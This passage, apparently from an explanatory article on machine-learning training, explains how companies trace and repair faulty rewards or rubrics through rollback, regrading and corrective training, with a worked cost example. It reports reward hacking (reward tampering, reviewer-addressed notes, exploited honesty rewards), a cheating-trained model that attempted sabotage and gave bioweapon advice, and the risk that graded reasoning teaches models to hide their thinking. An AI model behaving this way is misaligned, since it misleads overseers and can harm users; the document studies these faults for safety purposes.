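One of the problems behind the freeze was a misconfiguration that had let graders see a model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to hide what it is thinking. The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected two earlier models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, thinks that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed it. A sample of that size would almost certainly include an affected episode (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%), though the inspector would have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there.

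Tracing is harder when nobody knows which reward is at fault. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause several months later. Answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI then compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

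That reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet goblins became more common at nearly the same relative rate without that personality. OpenAI also found many goblins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, a later model. According to OpenAI, models learned the habit from the reward and wrote answers that mentioned goblins, and some of those answers then became training data.

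OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

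Harmful behaviour can also spread beyond the tasks a model was trained on. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. A company that finds a faulty rubric for pest questions should therefore test the trained model on other subjects.

### Rolling back, regrading and correcting

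The surest repair is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before the bad change and retrain from there. This removes everything the model has learned since then, including habits nobody has noticed, but the good training is lost too. It also requires that a clean checkpoint still exists.

In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments to keep the model from learning them again.

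A second option is to regrade the old answers under a sound standard and retrain on the new labels. This suits models trained on a fixed set of answers, such as those Ding and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation, because only the labels need correcting. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, so the old ones are less useful.

Corrective training keeps the affected model and trains it on new examples of better behaviour. It is usually the cheapest repair, and it may be the only practical one if the company has deleted its old checkpoints or found the fault long after the run ended. However, it can fix only the symptoms people know about.

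### Six hundred steps under the wrong rubric

Suppose the gardening company had approved its "direct answers" item, which makes the judge favour terse replies. The change goes live at step 2,000 of a training run, and somebody finds the fault at step 2,600. The run grades 512 answers per step, so the number of suspect scores is

600 × 512 = 307,200

Regrading all of them at a fifth of a cent each costs about $614. Restarting costs far more. If a step takes three minutes on 1,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each, it costs $100. The company saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, and its options are:

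| Option | Steps to repeat | Computing cost | Bad training kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from step 1,750 | 850 | $85,000 | None |
| Restart from step 2,000 | 600 | $60,000 | None, if the save came before the change |
| Restart from step 2,250 | 350 | $35,000 | 250 steps, or 128,000 scores |
| Regrade only | 0 | About $614 for grading | All 600 steps |

Regrading produces correct scores but doesn't change the assistant's weights. The company also can't just rerun the training with the new scores, because the restarted model would write different answers, which would need their own grades.

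Regrading is still worth doing first because it can show whether a restart is necessary. The company should compare each answer's advantage before and after, not only its score, because a faulty rubric that raised every score by one point would also have raised the averages by one point and left training unchanged. If the advantage changed sign for only 2% of answers, and rerunning the judge with the same rubric changes about as many, the company can probably keep the run. If it changed sign for 30% of answers about poisonous plants, a restart may be worth $60,000.

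The company can also use the regraded answers for corrective training. If the assistant wrote four answers to each question, the 307,200 answers cover 76,800 questions. The company could pair the best and worst answers to each question and train the assistant on the pairs to teach it the original preference.

Trying corrective training before restarting can make sense if the company finds the fault late. Suppose a routine revision had replaced the faulty item at step 2,600, but nobody noticed the harm until the run finished at step 10,000. Restarting from step 2,000 would mean repeating 8,000 steps for $800,000, even though 7,400 of them were graded under a sound rubric.

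In this example the change went live at a checkpoint, as the company's release process requires. If it had gone live at step 2,240, the last clean checkpoint would still have been step 2,000, and the company would have lost 240 good steps worth $24,000.

### Options lost with missing records

Each gap in the log removes or weakens one of these options:

| Missing record | What the company can no longer do | What it can do instead |
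|---|---|---|
| Training step | Identify the latest clean checkpoint | Use one that certainly predates the change |
| Hashes of the rubric and demonstrations | Regrade only the suspect scores | Regrade everything from the period |
| Text of the old standard | Regrade or restart under that standard | Write, test and approve a replacement |
| Question and answer | Regrade at all | Restart, or correct with new examples |
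| Judge's exact version | Separate the rubric's effect from a change of judge | Regrade everything with one known judge |
| Original score | Measure how far the change moved training | Regrade with both rubrics and estimate it |
| Account that requested the score | Trace the models that used it | Check every job that ran at the time |
| Approval | Tell an honest mistake from tampering | Review the account's other changes |

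In the worked example, losing the training steps could cost $25,000, the difference between restarting from step 1,750 and from step 2,000. A missing approval doesn't rule out any repair, but it leaves the company unsure whether it also has to look for an intruder. Even with a complete log, the company can't restart from a deleted checkpoint.

### Whether learned drift can be reversed

Chen and colleagues write that drift learned from a contaminated rubric "cannot be reversed by subsequently replacing the rubric", and they warn that the damage may be permanent. They cite Ding and colleagues for the first claim, which is true if it means that a new rubric is not enough by itself. The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that no later training can remove the drift.

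Ding and colleagues call the drift persistent, which is a weaker claim than calling it irreversible. Their comparison of models trained on the original and biased labels shows that the bias reached the weights. It doesn't show what would happen if a biased model were trained further on correct labels. It gives some support to starting again from the earlier model, because training on the original labels improved that model.

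Restoring the rubric and continuing the run may not be enough, because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model writes. Suppose the assistant used to write a thorough answer 30% of the time, and the bad rubric has cut this to 0.1%. With four answers to each of 128 questions, about 97 questions per step used to get at least one thorough answer. Now only about one question every two steps does, so the corrected grader rarely has a thorough answer to reward. Corrective training avoids this problem by showing the model thorough answers that someone else has written or selected.

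Corrective training can fix a model's behavior in some settings but not others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming environments where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, then also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. As The Decoder points out, this kind of fault is especially hard to spot because the model seems normal in everyday conversation.

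Other results are more encouraging. Anthropic asked its model Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's safety scores and a perfect result, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But a model trained under a bad rubric may be harder to correct, because it has learned something wrong, while the checkpoint mostly lacked good training. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

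Anthropic's later work on Mythos 5 comes closer to testing reversal. Anthropic trained a second branch from a checkpoint midway through training, using more of the tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. It then measured how often and how badly each model explained away evidence that it should stop, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average score was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new branch. Later training therefore reduced an existing fault, and the extra tasks more than doubled the reduction. The result comes from one model and a simulated test that another model graded, and nobody had traced the original fault to a particular reward.

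Corrective training is therefore a reasonable repair when a restart costs too much, provided the company tests the model in every setting where people use it, not just the one where it was corrected. The gardening company should also keep the checkpoint from step 2,000 as a baseline. If the corrected assistant still answers a parent's question about a poisonous berry with a bare "No" more often than that checkpoint did, it needs more work before customers use it.
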